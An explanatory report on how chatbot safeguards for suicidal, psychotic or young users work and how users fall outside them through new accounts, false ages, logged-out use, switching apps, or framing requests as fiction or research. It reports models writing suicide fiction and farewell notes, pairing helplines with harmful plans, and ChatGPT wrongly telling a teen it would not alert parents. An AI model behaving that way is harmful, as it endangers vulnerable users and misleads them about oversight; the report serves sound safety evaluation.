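# Circumvention and substitution as limits on chatbot safeguards for at-risk users

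## What are system-layer safeguards, and how can a user fall outside them?

A consumer chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Meta AI consists of a language model, which writes the replies, and the product around it, which includes an app, an account system, monitors and rules. Companies try to protect vulnerable users through both. A *model-layer safeguard* is behaviour the developer trains into the model, such as declining to give self-harm instructions, and it stays with the model in any product unless someone retrains it. A *system-layer safeguard* is a protection the company builds around the model in one product, such as a crisis detector, a rule that hands a conversation to a different model, a parental alert, an age check or an account ban. System-layer safeguards matter most for *at-risk users*, people for whom a chatbot conversation carries a raised risk of serious harm, for example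 because of suicidal thoughts, psychosis, an eating disorder or young age.

A 2026 census cited in Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a product test by an American non-profit that rates technology for families, found that 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used an AI chatbot. Most of that use has nothing to do with distress. In Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), 12% of US teenagers said they had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. A study with a broader question, cited in NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), found that up to one in five teenagers and young adults used digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health.

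### The path of a message

OpenAI has described several stages that a message can pass through when a user tells ChatGPT they are thinking about suicide. Anthropic and Meta run versions of some of these stages.

*Safety routing* means automatically passing a sensitive conversation to a different model or response mode before the reply is written. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send some conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), whichever model the person had chosen. The company said it did this because reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained in a statement reproduced on the developer Simon Willison's blog that the switch is temporary and happens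 message by message, and that ChatGPT names the active model when a user asks. A month later, OpenAI (2025) said that sensitive messages from people using a non-reasoning model or the automatic setting would instead go to GPT-5 Instant, which answers faster. ChatGPT's default model has changed since these 2025 descriptions, and the present routing may differ.

The chosen model then writes a reply shaped by its training. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes models trained since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions, respond with empathy and point to a helpline. In October 2025, OpenAI retrained the default model with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that this reduced inadequate responses by 65 to 80%, by the company's own measure.

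The next safeguard is a set of classifiers, small models that sort text into categories. If one of them labels a reply as a breach of the model's safety training, ChatGPT blocks it, with stronger protection for minors and for people who have not logged in. A message that looks harmless by itself can be alarming given what the same person wrote last week, so OpenAI added "safety summaries" in May 2026. A separate model writes these short factual notes about earlier warning signs, and ChatGPT can use them in later chats. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), safe-response performance in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. OpenAI measured both improvements in test conversations that imitate high-risk users, so the figures show little about how often real users benefit.

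On Claude.ai, Anthropic uses a classifier that scans the conversation and, when it detects possible suicidal thoughts, triggers a banner with helplines for the user's country. The company's self-harm protocol extends detection to people worried about someone else and to fiction with strong themes of suicide. Some users also see a link to a digital safety plan, a short personal plan for getting through such moments. Common Sense Media (2026) tested Claude, which is meant for adults only, using accounts representing 13- to 17-year-olds. Signals of crisis brought up the option to call or text a hotline, and Claude held firm when testers pushed back or tried to change the subject.

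Only software reads the message until a company considers telling someone else, at which point human reviewers get involved. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the procedure for adults. The user names another adult, who has a week to accept. If the monitoring system later flags a serious self-harm concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, and trained staff review the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a brief notice that includes none of the chat. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can receive similar notices.

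Meta's reviewers check every flagged chat before alerting parents, and they lean towards alerting when a teenager's intent is ambiguous. The alerts go only to parents who use Instagram's supervision tools, initially in four countries (Meta, *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations*, 2026). Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services when a user of any age seems at imminent risk of suicide. OpenAI, by contrast, said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because of the private nature of ChatGPT conversations.

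The last stage is action on the account. OpenAI's bans mainly concern danger to others. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the company revokes access when it finds a bannable offence, and may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Anthropic requires users to be at least 18 and disables accounts it confirms belong to minors. OpenAI admits teenagers from 13 but places them in a separate mode if they say they are under 18 or its software estimates that they are, a change described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

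The two layers are not always easy to separate. Anthropic sorts its measures into "model behavior" and "product safeguards", and it counts the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude receives before every conversation on Claude.ai, as model behaviour. But those instructions are part of Claude.ai, so a person who reaches the same model another way may not receive them. Anthropic's published test scores were measured without the system prompt and therefore describe the trained model alone. Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with clear risk and in 86% of longer test scenarios. ChatGPT for Teens is almost entirely in the system layer. Common Sense Media describes it as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features, with no separate model underneath. If OpenAI mistakes a teenager's account for an adult's,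 the teen mode does not switch on.

### Four conditions

All of these protections work only if the risk shows in the text, the account is the one that the company or the parent knows about, the age on file is right, and the conversation passes through this product.

| Safeguard | Announced by | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block replies or bring up crisis resources | OpenAI, Anthropic | Visible risk, this product |
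| Safety routing | OpenAI | Visible risk, this product |
| Notes carried between chats | OpenAI | Visible risk, known account, this product |
| Alert to a parent | OpenAI, Meta | Visible risk, known account, right age, this product |
| Alert to an adult's chosen contact | OpenAI | Visible risk, known account, right age, this product |
| Teen mode or adults-only rule | OpenAI, Meta (teen settings); Anthropic (adults only) | Right age, known account, this product |
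| Account ban for planning violence | OpenAI | Visible risk, known account, this product |

A model's trained behaviour can respond only to danger that the conversation reveals, but it does not depend on identifying the account holder, and it works in any product that uses the same model.

The first condition is less reliable than it looks. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Hamilton Morrin (2026) argues from clinical experience that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript, because two people can write similar things in very different states, and the patients at highest risk are sometimes the ones who say least. Morrin also lists compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people as harms that can occur without any alarming message. Users can also practise *concealment*, which means deliberately leaving out or disguising signs of risk so that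 a monitor, parent or reviewer does not see them, for instance by presenting a personal request as somebody else's problem.

Users whose chats show that they are at risk may not get help either. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. According to NPR, her parents, best friend and therapist did not know how bad things were, but she had written about it to ChatGPT for months, in chats that ran to nearly 1,800 pages. Trusted Contact launched fifteen months after her death, and it works only for adults who have named someone beforehand.

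The second condition fails when a person opens a new account, uses a friend's, or never had the account that the safeguard depends on. Parents receive no notice about an account they have not linked, and notes from earlier chats presumably stay with the account used for those chats. The third condition fails when a user gives a false birthdate or when an age estimate classifies a 15-year-old as an adult. In all these cases, the person still uses the product, but its safeguard does not apply to them. This report calls this *circumvention*, whether or not the person intended it.

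When the fourth condition fails, the person turns to *substitution*, which means moving the same conversation to another product, model or access route after a restriction. The nearest alternative is another mainstream chatbot, which many teenagers already have. Faverio and Sidoti (2025), in *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*, surveyed 1,458 US teenagers for Pew and found that 64% used chatbots, and about three in ten of those surveyed did so every day. ChatGPT was used by 59%, Gemini by 23%, Meta AI by 20%, Copilot by 14%, Character.ai by 9% and Claude by 3%. These shares add up to 128%, twice the 64% who used any chatbot, so the average teenage user had used about two of the six. They may therefore be able to move a conversation just by opening an app already on their phone.

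Users can also turn to chatbots that the original company monitors less closely or not at all. An *API* is the interface through which software sends requests to a company's model without using its consumer app. A *wrapper app* is a third party's product that runs on another company's model through an API. It inherits the model's training but does not automatically include the original product's banners and alerts. Anthropic's protocol, for example, describes automated crisis detection for its consumer-facing application. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. A *companion app*, such as Character.ai, is a chatbot built for friendship, romance or role-play with a persistent character. It may have its own safeguards, but an alert that a parent has set up on ChatGPT does not work there.

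A company can try to address the first three conditions within its own product by using safety summaries, searching for a banned user's other accounts and estimating users' ages with software. Each of these measures requires closer monitoring of users, and none applies when a person switches to a competitor's product.

### Evasion, accident and failure

When no alert goes out, the safeguard has often failed without the user doing anything to get around it. OpenAI has acknowledged that its classifiers sometimes score content as less severe than it is, and that parts of the model's safety training can weaken as a conversation grows long. Common Sense Media tested parental alerts on more than a dozen new teen accounts, each linked to a parent. The testers explicitly disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating in conversations of up to an hour, and no alert arrived. Accounts that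 had been through weeks of crisis testing produced four alerts in all, one of them three days after the first crisis-level message.

OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. Some of the test accounts had been linked that long and others had not, so the delay may explain some of the missing alerts but not all of them. The conversations were also staged and came from one part of California, so they cannot give a failure rate for real teenagers. They do show that a parent may receive no alert even when all four conditions hold, apart from the tester's invented identity.

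Deliberate evasion is a different problem, in which the user knows or guesses that a safeguard exists and acts to avoid it. OpenAI concedes that this can succeed. Its announcement of parental controls, quoted in Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts*, describes guardrails as helpful but "not foolproof". A more sensitive classifier would catch more of the explicit disclosures that now go unflagged, but it would do little about teenagers who have learned what not to write and nothing about those who have stopped using the chatbot.

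Other people fall outside these safeguards without trying. A child may use the family tablet under a parent's login. A student may confide in a homework app without knowing whose model runs it. A person in crisis may be writing a novel about suicide and intend it as fiction. Anthropic shows its crisis banner for such fiction, which makes sense for this person, who may need the helpline, although novelists who are in no danger also see it. The monitor analyzes only the text, and the same page could come from a novelist who is not at risk, someone hiding a plan behind a story, or a novelist who is at risk.

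## Does calling a request fiction or research defeat the safeguards?

Novelists, students, bereaved relatives and suicide prevention workers all have reasons to ask a chatbot about suicide, and someone in danger can give the same reasons. Newer models almost never encourage suicide openly, but many will still write a story about suicide or a farewell letter when asked.

### Stories and farewell notes

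The broadest evidence comes from Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit that studies AI behaviour. In August 2026, it published an evaluation of 77 model variants from eight developers, released between May 2024 and July 2026. Software simulated 157 users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them difficult edge cases, and held more than 50,000 conversations with the models. Automated judges scored each conversation for 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. OpenAI and Anthropic helped make the simulated users realistic. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), the two companies scanned their users' chats and shared anonymised patterns but not the conversations themselves.

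The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they pointed users to human support more often than older models did. They also reinforced delusions and mania less. The newest models did this in about 2 to 36% of simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before* reports that Chinese models did worse overall and rarely directed users to other people for help. The percentages cover only delusions and mania, and the rate of help with suicide fiction may be quite different.

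Recent models still helped with creative writing even when the details suggested that the story was about the user's own suicide. They rarely gave practical help with preparing for death, and when they did, it was usually with something like a farewell note to loved ones. Transluce attributes many of the remaining problems to models treating the user's situation as a practical task to complete.

Sarah Schwettmann, the organisation's chief scientist, told Axios that while she was working on the evaluation, a friend showed her suicide fiction that Claude had been writing. It included a prediction of how Schwettmann might react. A careful human reader would probably ask why a real friend appeared in the story, though this doesn't prove that the person who requested it is in danger.

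It is less certain how much harm such help does. Seven of the 14 behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The other seven are exploratory, and help with suicide fiction appears to be one of them, since Transluce identified it during the evaluation and calls it a gray area. The simulations show that models keep writing but cannot establish whether the writing makes a real person less safe. For some people, it may be a way of coping.

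Replies also increasingly mix harmful and helpful material. A reply may contain advice to seek support, followed by the harmful text the user asked for. Axios reports that this is an improvement on older systems, which more often produced harmful content with no supportive message. But a company that counted every reply with a helpline number as a success would overlook the harmful text in these mixed replies.

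The main results come from developers' APIs, so they mostly test the models' training, not the products built around them. Transluce also obtained special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to compare the APIs with the consumer apps, and found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from their resource banners. If that also holds for requests framed as fiction, the apps add a helpline but do not change the story the model writes.

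By the time of the test, the older models were available only through APIs, so their high rates may differ from what people experienced in ChatGPT or Gemini when those models were current. The three companies that gave special access signed legal agreements with the evaluator. The evaluator published a template of those agreements and released the transcripts and scores for others to check.

### The "Fake Friend" test of 2025

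The failures were cruder a year earlier. For *Fake friend* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds. One persona asked about self-harm and suicide, another about eating disorders and the third about substance abuse. The researchers used 20 set prompts for each persona, in conversations of up to two hours. At the time, ChatGPT had no parental controls and did not verify users' stated ages.

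The group then repeated the 60 prompts through OpenAI's API until it had 1,200 responses. Vilcarino (2025) reported for Education Week that more than half were harmful. The prompts ranged from requests for advice on suicide to requests for help hiding intoxication at school, according to NewsNation's *‘Sycophantic’ ChatGPT encourages dangerous behavior*.

The researchers chose prompts that invited harmful answers, so this share does not show how often real teenagers would receive them. The campaign group also judged the answers itself. A model can answer the same message differently each time, but repeating the prompts showed that the harmful answers were not one-offs. However, the researchers sent the repeated prompts through the API, so the figure of more than half describes the model's behaviour and not the protections in the ChatGPT app.

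In both the app transcripts and the newer findings from 2026, a warning could come with the requested material. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the app conversations. Its report, published by PBS as *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, describes a chatbot that typically warned against risky activity and then gave detailed, personalised plans for it. In 2026, the material that came with a warning was more often a story or a letter than a dangerous plan.

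### The dispute in *Raine v. OpenAI*

One lawsuit depends partly on who is responsible when a user disguises what he wants. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they write that he began using ChatGPT in September 2024, mainly for help with schoolwork.

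The Raines allege that ChatGPT was discussing suicide methods with their son Adam by January 2025 and helping him plan his death by April. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 times that he mentioned suicide, while ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* gives both numbers from the original complaint.

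OpenAI responded in November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause the death. It said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). The company's lawyers also argued that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings (The Decoder, *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*). Presenting a request as fiction or research is one way to disguise intent.

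OpenAI called this misuse and cited its terms of use. According to Lawler's *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites terms of use violations*, those terms bar teenagers from using ChatGPT without parental consent and bar all users from bypassing its protective measures or using it for suicide or self-harm. The company also invoked Section 230, a US law that shields online services from liability for much of what their users post.

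Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing". He objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (quoted in Carrier Management, 2025).

OpenAI's argument has some force. If a person gives a false but plausible reason for a request, the company may have no way to know, and a warning repeated 100 times is evidence that the safeguard operated. But if the family's figures are accurate, the system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide, so it detected signs of risk whatever pretext came with some of the messages. Disguise therefore does not fully explain why the conversations continued as they did. The 100 referrals do not explain this either, because a reply can contain both a referral and harmful material.

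The terms of use are also an odd defence against a claim about protecting vulnerable users. OpenAI built its crisis safeguards for people with suicidal thoughts, and a rule against using ChatGPT for suicide does not stop them from writing to it. Whether the rule limits OpenAI's legal liability is a separate question for the court. The case was still open in April 2026, when International Business Times UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'* listed it among the suits OpenAI was defending.

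### Why a detector struggles with fiction

Most people who write fiction about suicide are presumably in no danger, which makes it difficult for even a fairly accurate system to detect those who are.

Suppose a company's users have 100,000 conversations about suicide that are framed as fiction, and 2% of these, or 2,000, come from people at risk. The company's detector flags 70% of the conversations from people at risk (its sensitivity) and 10% of the rest (its false-positive rate).

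The detector flags 1,400 of the 2,000 at-risk conversations and 9,800 of the other 98,000. Only 12.5% of its 11,200 flags are correct, even though it is seven times as likely to flag an at-risk conversation as any other. If 0.5% of the conversations came from people at risk instead of 2%, the share of correct flags would fall to 3.4%.

The table compares this detector with a more sensitive one, and with a rule that requires an earlier warning sign before it flags anyone.

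| What triggers a flag | Conversations flagged | At-risk conversations among them | Share of flags that are right | At-risk conversations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story alone (70% sensitivity, 10% false positives) | 11,200 | 1,400 | 12.5% | 600 |
| Story alone, more sensitive setting (90% sensitivity, 30% false positives) | 31,200 | 1,800 | 5.8% | 200 |
| Story flagged at the first setting, plus an earlier warning sign | 756 | 560 | 74% | 1,440 |

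Whether 12.5% is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. A helpline banner distracts a novelist only briefly, so showing it to 9,800 people who do not need it may be acceptable if it also reaches 1,400 who might. Human review is more burdensome. At ten minutes each, 11,200 flags would take staff about 1,870 hours, including more than 1,600 on false alarms. Reviewers would also see much the same text that the detector used, so they may not correct its mistakes. A mistaken message to a parent or a friend is more harmful still, because it can expose private writing and damage trust.

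Requests with a research purpose create the same difficulty. A student in danger may ask the same question as a student writing about suicide prevention, and both may really have an essay due.

The assumed sensitivity of 70% may also be too high for people who play down their distress. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes mPACT, a benchmark from the company Mpathic in which trained psychologists hold long conversations with chatbots. Licensed clinicians write the scenarios, which include both explicit and subtle expressions of risk. Such tests have found that leading chatbots are getting better with overt signs of suicidal intent but still struggle with subtle cues over longer conversations.

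*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, presents another method, SIM-VAIL, which uses simulated users who vary in both their psychiatric vulnerability and their aim for the conversation. A judge model scores individual turns on 13 clinically relevant dimensions, and clinicians annotated conversations to validate the method. It suits cases where people minimise their distress, because the evaluators know about the vulnerability even when the user hardly mentions it, and can check whether a reply that looks harmless by itself was a poor one for that person. A detector in a real product lacks this information. Users can also hide risk from it without using fiction, and some users of companion apps do so with codewords.

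### What earlier messages add

What a person wrote before the story can often be a better sign of risk than the story itself. The last row of the table assumes that 40% of the people at risk had written something alarming earlier in the session, compared with 2% of everyone else. That gives 800 at-risk conversations and 1,960 others with alarming earlier messages. If the detector works as well on these conversations as on the rest, it flags 560 of the 800 and 196 of the 1,960, so 74% of the conversations it flags come from people at risk.

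But the rule misses 1,440 of the 2,000 people at risk, more than twice as many as the detector that uses the story alone. Most of them had given no earlier sign, perhaps because they had just opened the chat or had been careful throughout. The gain may also be smaller in practice, since the detector may pick up much the same clues in the story as in the earlier messages. A company could use both rules, showing a banner after any of the 11,200 flags and sending only the 756 conversations with an earlier sign to human reviewers.

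For this to work, the chatbot has to keep taking an earlier disclosure into account after the topic changes. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tests this with a simulated user who discloses suicidal thoughts at one of three levels of severity and continues until the chatbot refers them to outside help. The user declines, asks to talk about something else, and sends ten scripted lines about medieval history, whatever the chatbot replies. Each chatbot goes through 150 conversations, ten for each of 15 opening messages. The history questions are harmless, so any continued concern in the replies must come from the earlier disclosure. The same design would work with a short story in place of medieval history.

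A fixed script makes chatbots easy to compare, but a real user reacts to what the chatbot writes. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) simulates a teenager who does this in conversations of up to 20 exchanges. It runs the same clinician-reviewed scenario in several branches. When the chatbot refuses a request or sets a safety limit, the teenager accepts the limit in one branch and pushes back in another. Because the case is otherwise the same, a difference between the branches reflects the teenager's reaction. A user may say that a request is for fiction or research only after the chatbot has refused it. A chatbot that judged this explanation without considering the refused request would miss the best evidence of what the user wants.

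OpenAI's safety summaries can carry such clues into later chats, but they cannot help with a person whose first message is already a story.

### What writers would lose from a blanket refusal

A company could avoid the detection problem by refusing all fiction about suicide. In the example, this would block 2,000 conversations from people at risk and 98,000 from people who are not. Suicide is a central subject of *Hamlet*, *Anna Karenina* and *The Bell Jar*, but the chatbot could not help a writer with such a scene. It would also turn away a bereaved sister who wants to write about her brother, or a charity that needs a script for a training film.

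Refusals might also harm some of the 2,000 people at risk. A story may be the only form in which they are ready to mention suicide, and a refusal could end the conversation. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, found a related problem in OLMo-2-32b, an openly available language model. As simulated users gave more signs of suicide risk over several messages, the model became less likely to invite them to keep talking. Clinical best practice is to do the opposite, and Judd and colleagues warn that such withdrawal may discourage people from seeking help or leave them feeling dismissed. They tested only one model and suggest only cautiously that others behave similarly.

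A narrower rule would restrict dangerous details instead of the subject. A novel can depict a suicide and its effect on a family without accurate information about a method. If the model leaves out that information for everyone, the safeguard does not depend on whether the user is really a novelist, and most writers lose little. The same rule would apply to someone who claims to be doing research, although a toxicologist or clinician who needs the information would have to find it elsewhere.

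Farewell notes remain a problem because they need not contain any dangerous information. The same letter could be for a character in a novel or part of someone's preparations for death, and only the user's intent distinguishes the two. A model can respond by offering something other than the requested text. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London tested this kind of situation with a simulated user called Lee, whose delusions grew over 116 turns of conversation. International Business Times UK reports that Lee asked for a letter explaining his theories to his relatives. GPT-5.2 declined to write it and proposed a different message, which acknowledged that his thoughts had felt overwhelming and that he could not carry the weight alone. Lee's delusions were plain by then, however, and a user who says a farewell note is for a novel may give the model much less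 evidence of risk.

When the signs are ambiguous, the model can ask who the letter is for, or how the writer is doing. A novelist has to send only one extra message, and a person in danger gets an opening to say more. Models do not yet ask such questions reliably. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a set of test conversations developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, the set contains 1,215 synthetic conversations, and just over half are not acute. The results show that models have improved but still have difficulty asking for the right context and judging urgency. OpenAI built the test and used its own GPT-5.6 Sol to grade the answers, so these findings are not independent, though a company has little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own models. Asking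 also depends on an honest answer, and someone who lied about writing a novel to get the letter can also lie about who it is for.

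## What happens when protection depends on one account?

A parental alert depends both on an accurate reading of what a teenager writes and on the teenager writing it from the account the parent has linked. Account bans have a similar weakness, because a banned person may be able to open another account.

### How a parent's link works

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT on 29 September 2025, about a month after Adam Raine's parents sued the company. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), a parent invites a teenager to link accounts, and the link begins only when the teenager accepts. Teenagers can also invite a parent.

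The parent can then manage about a dozen settings but never sees the conversations. The teenager can see the settings but not change them. According to Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen*, voice mode, image generation and a filter for sensitive content are on by default. Quiet Hours, when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT, stay off until the parent sets a schedule.

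Either the parent or the teenager can end the link between their accounts at any time. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a help page from autumn 2026, explains that if the teenager does this, the parent gets a notice but loses control of the settings and receives no more alerts about that account. The link also ends when OpenAI concludes that the teenager has turned 18. If OpenAI is wrong about the teenager's age, the teenager may have to verify it and accept a new invitation before alerts can resume.

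OpenAI alerts parents to serious self-harm concerns and, since September 2026, signs of disordered eating. Trained reviewers assess each case before a parent is alerted. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, told Engadget that the reviewers are full-time employees and that the company aims to notify parents within an hour of the message. OpenAI also notifies parents if it deactivates a linked account over conversations about violence.

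In 2025, a teenager's account got extra content limits when it was linked to a parent's. With ChatGPT for Teens, launched on 18 August 2026, OpenAI began applying those limits to any account it treats as a teenager's. A teenager without a linked parent now gets the content limits, but nobody receives alerts about that teenager.

Meta's protections for young users rely on Instagram's supervision tools, and other companies' protections also depend on how the child reaches the chatbot. Google offers one version of Gemini for children under 13 and another with protections for teenagers. Common Sense Media's *Google’s Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) rated both as high risk and described them as adult versions with some safety features added. xAI's chatbot, Grok, is available through an app, a website and an account on the social network X. Common Sense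 Media's tests, which included Grok's Kids Mode, found unacceptable risks for under-18s on all three. A restriction a parent sets in the app would help only if it also applied on the website and on X.

### Ways around the link

In October 2025, days after the controls appeared, a Washington Post columnist whose child knows technology well tested them. He got around them in five minutes by opening a new account on the same computer, according to a summary of his column in the Greek outlet LiFO. The alert about a dangerous conversation took 24 hours to arrive, and the setting that blocks image generation did not always work. This was one adult's test, but opening an account takes no special skill.

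At the launch, Consumer Reports also pointed out that a teenager could use ChatGPT without logging in. The link then has no effect, because there is no account to connect to the parent's.

Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) noted that a teenager who unlinks their account ends adult oversight, but the parent is notified. If the teenager instead keeps the link and writes from another account, the parent gets no notice. The parent still sees a linked account and may take the lack of alerts as a good sign.

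The controls belong to the account, so they should still apply when a teenager logs in on another device, such as a school computer or a friend's phone. They do not apply if the friend is already logged in and the teenager uses the friend's account.

| What the teenager does | What stops working | What has changed since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a new account with their real age | Alerts, the parent's settings | The teen mode now applies without a link |
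| Opens a new account with an adult age | Alerts, the parent's settings, the teen mode | OpenAI now tries to estimate the user's age |
| Unlinks the account | Alerts, the parent's settings | The teen mode stays on |
| Uses ChatGPT without logging in | Everything tied to an account | The announcement of ChatGPT for Teens has no specific measure for this |
| Uses an adult's account | Alerts, the parent's settings, the teen mode | An age estimate may reflect the adult's use as well as the teenager's |

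None of these changes restores the alert. If OpenAI correctly estimates that a new account's holder is 15, it turns on the teen mode, but the parent still has no link to the account. To link it, the parent would have to learn that it exists, and the teenager would have to accept another invitation.

Alerts may have become faster. In Common Sense Media's tests, the two alerts that arrived after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens came within an hour, compared with 24 hours for the columnist. Zhu, in *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls*, also found delayed enforcement, along with weak age checks, when she tested a simulated teen account for the Family Online Safety Institute. It is unclear whether the image setting has improved, since Common Sense Media did not test image generation.

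### Common Sense Media's assessment of ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media published the most detailed test of these controls in October 2026. Its testers sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, about half in July and August, before ChatGPT for Teens launched, and the rest between 25 August and 28 September. Most of the test accounts gave ages from 13 to 17. The organisation rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until independent tests confirm that the protections work.

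The testers posed as four fictional teenagers aged 13 to 17: one with suicidal thoughts, one who self-harmed and two with eating disorders. For each teenager, they used several of the new accounts described earlier, none of which produced alerts.

Older accounts did produce some alerts. Testers had used one account for several weeks before the launch, and child psychiatrists judged that 541 of its 990 prompts called for a crisis resource. The linked parent received two alerts, one three hours and the other three days after the first crisis-level message. On another account, used after the launch, 251 of 450 prompts called for a crisis resource, and two alerts arrived within an hour of the tests on those topics. Neither of these alerts showed when the conversation had taken place, and no more arrived even though the crisis conversations continued.

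A parent may not need a new alert for every message, but without a time on the alert, they cannot tell whether the teenager wrote the message an hour ago or several days ago. Common Sense Media compares this with mental health apps designed for teenagers, where similar disclosures in its tests led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes.

The organisation concluded that alerts seem to depend more on a history of worrying conversations than on how serious a single message is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework might disclose suicidal thoughts for the first time without setting off an alert.

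OpenAI instead attributes the missing alerts to the three-hour delay after accounts are linked. It told Marketplace that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded before activation of parental controls was complete". In KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, a spokesperson said more firmly that the researchers had not waited long enough after linking the accounts. Tom Siegel, who led the tests, replied that several accounts had been linked for longer than the activation period and still produced no alerts.

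Both explanations predict alerts on old accounts and none on new ones, so that overall pattern does not show which is correct. The accounts that Siegel cites are evidence against OpenAI's explanation, but the lack of alerts on them does not prove that the account's history matters. The classifiers may have missed the messages, or the reviewers may have decided against an alert. Some eating-disorder alerts may also be missing because OpenAI did not switch them on until 10 September, about two weeks into the second round of tests.

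A better test would link every account at least a day in advance. Some accounts would be new, some would have months of ordinary homework conversations, and some would have earlier crisis conversations. Testers would then have the same conversation on every account, so any difference in alerts would more likely come from the account's history.

The delay is a problem even if it explains every missing alert. A parent who links the accounts because of an immediate worry may get no alerts for the first few hours. OpenAI added a mention of the delay to its help page only after Common Sense Media had shared a draft of its findings.

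OpenAI's objection about activation does not apply to the crisis replies, which Common Sense Media scored separately. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists chose 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource. Testers sent them from linked accounts with a stated age of 13, before and after the launch.

| What the reply included | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
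| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| A crisis hotline, in replies about suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |

The clinical reviewers often found the new replies sound, and sometimes better than the old ones. ChatGPT generally did not provide self-harm methods or plans for restricting food, and it recommended talking to an adult more often. A 13-year-old may find a trusted adult more useful than a hotline. But some teenagers cannot safely talk to the adults at home. One of the invented teenagers lived with an abusive father and said she would be in danger if ChatGPT contacted him. For someone like her, a hotline or a professional may be the only safe suggestion.

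Before the launch, almost all replies to these prompts contained a question, often about whether the teenager was safe at that moment. Afterwards, only 13% did, so ChatGPT had fewer chances to get information about how urgent the situation was.

The comparison cannot show that the teen mode caused these changes, because OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between July and September. Common Sense Media also did not measure how closely its scorers agreed, which matters more for judgements about a reply's quality than for whether it named a hotline.

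In one conversation on a linked account, ChatGPT told a supposed 16-year-old that it would not contact their parents, although parental notifications were on. A teenager who believes this may write more openly and then feel betrayed when an alert goes out. In another, a tester described signs of psychosis and then claimed to have been joking. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory, though it still recommended speaking to an adult. The reply does not show whether OpenAI's monitoring system kept its own record.

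ChatGPT's Study mode is meant to guide pupils through their homework with hints and questions. Parents can set Study Hours, when new chats start in this mode, but testers could leave it by slightly changing a message. ChatGPT then completed every assignment. Even within Study mode, it offered to show the answer in 43% of replies to the linked 13-year-old and 90% of replies to an unlinked 17-year-old.

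When Study mode was off, a reminder to use it appeared in 91% of test runs, but ChatGPT still did the homework in all 80 runs. Before the launch, it had done so in about 80% of runs. Quiet Hours worked better because they shut the app completely, but testers could still get around them by changing a setting on the device.

Skipping a homework hint is much less serious than missing a suicide warning, but these findings show that a parent can set a schedule and not know it isn't working.

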